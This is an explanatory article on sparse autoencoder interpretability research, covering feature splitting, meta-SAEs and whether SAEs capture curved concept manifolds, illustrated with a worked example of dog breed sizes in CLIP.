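To test whether an SAE finds a complete set of features, researchers inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size. Inserting such features usually improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so it had missed some information altogether. Other features were versions of ones the smaller SAE already had, and inserting them made the reconstruction worse unless the researchers removed the old versions.

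Training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first is one way to test whether features can be divided. One such "meta-SAE", with 2,304 features, rebuilt each direction from about four of them. For example, it rebuilt a feature for Albert Einstein from features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so these lists of parts are incomplete.

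The same thing could happen with dog breeds. ImageNet has three sizes each of schnauzer and poodle. A small SAE could represent these six breeds with five features, for "schnauzer", "poodle", "small", "medium" and "large", two of which are active for each dog. A larger SAE could have one feature per breed, with only one active for each dog. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution, even if the vision model stores size and type separately. In that case, a "giant schnauzer" feature would detect the breed well but misrepresent how the model stores it.

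Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the dictionary size to suit their task. That is reasonable if the task is to detect giant schnauzers, but it doesn't help researchers find out whether the model has a giant schnauzer concept. Shi and colleagues make the related point that an SAE can score well while splitting one of the network's features into several.

### If size is a curve

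The explanations so far all assume that a concept is a direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) argues that many concepts are instead curves or curved surfaces, called manifolds. For example, days of the week form a loop in Llama 3.1's vectors. Dogs vary continuously in size, coat and muzzle length, so a vision model might store these properties as manifolds too.

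Suppose CLIP stores a dog's size as a position on a quarter circle of radius 10, with the smallest dogs at 0° and the largest at 90°. A dog at angle $\theta$ has the vector $(10\cos\theta,\; 10\sin\theta)$. Let beagles be at 35° and English foxhounds at 55°.

An SAE can represent every size perfectly with two features, one along each axis. The beagle then has activations of 8.2 and 5.7, and the foxhound has 5.7 and 8.2. Neither feature is specific to beagles, but the two activations together give the dog's size. Bhalla and colleagues call it capture when a small, fixed group of features covers the whole curve in this way.

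If only one feature can be active at a time, the SAE has to divide the curve into sections, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. With all sizes equally common, the best divisions are:

| Features | Sections | Beagle and foxhound | Squared length lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0–30°, 30–60°, 60–90° | Same feature | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0–22.5°, 22.5–45°, 45–67.5°, 67.5–90° | Different features | 1.3% |

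Someone using the second SAE might report separate beagle and foxhound features, while someone using the first would find only a "medium-sized dog" feature. Both SAEs describe the same curve, and the boundaries between their features give no information about CLIP. The difference would barely affect the stability score, because the middle feature of the first SAE has a cosine of 0.98 with both middle features of the second. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that instability can arise from equally valid divisions of one curve.

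Editing a single feature also becomes unreliable. In the SAE with two features, adding 5 to the beagle's second activation moves the vector to an angle of 53°, close to the foxhound, but also increases its length from 10 to 13.5, a length no real dog has in this example. Turning the beagle into a foxhound properly also requires lowering the first activation.

Bhalla and colleagues tested five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs needed many more features to represent each curve than the dimensions it occupies, and individual features covered overlapping sections. With calendar years, some features responded to the decade, while others responded to the last digit and so were active every ten years. The researchers call this mixture of capture and tiling "dilution".

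The type of SAE influences how it divides a curve. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate, while TopK SAEs suit concepts that lie at different angles and all need the same number of dimensions. In the earlier schnauzer example, where the three sizes lay on a straight line, no single ReLU feature could pick out the middle one. On the quarter circle, a feature pointing at 45° with a threshold of 9.66 can, because it is active only between 30° and 60°. If size changes only the *length* of the vector, all three breeds lie at the same angle, and a TopK SAE that separates concepts by angle would give them the same feature at different strengths.

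It is unclear how far this objection applies to breeds. Bhalla and colleagues' evidence comes from artificial data and a language model, and they describe the word "manifold" as partly a hope. Breeds also differ from years because breeders keep them distinct. If photographs of beagles and foxhounds form separate clusters with few dogs in between, one feature per cluster describes them fairly. Size could still vary continuously within and across those clusters.

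One could use ImageNet's labels to check whether a dog feature helps tile a curve of sizes or responds to a single breed, by plotting its average activation on each of the 118 breeds against the breed's typical height. A size feature's activation would rise to a peak at some height and fall again, however the breeds otherwise look. A beagle feature would be active on beagles and stay low on other breeds of the same height. To find features that tile the same curve, Bhalla and colleagues recommend looking at which features tend to activate together or exclude each other. In their comparison, this method correctly grouped features for colours, days and temperatures, while grouping by the similarity of decoder directions did not.
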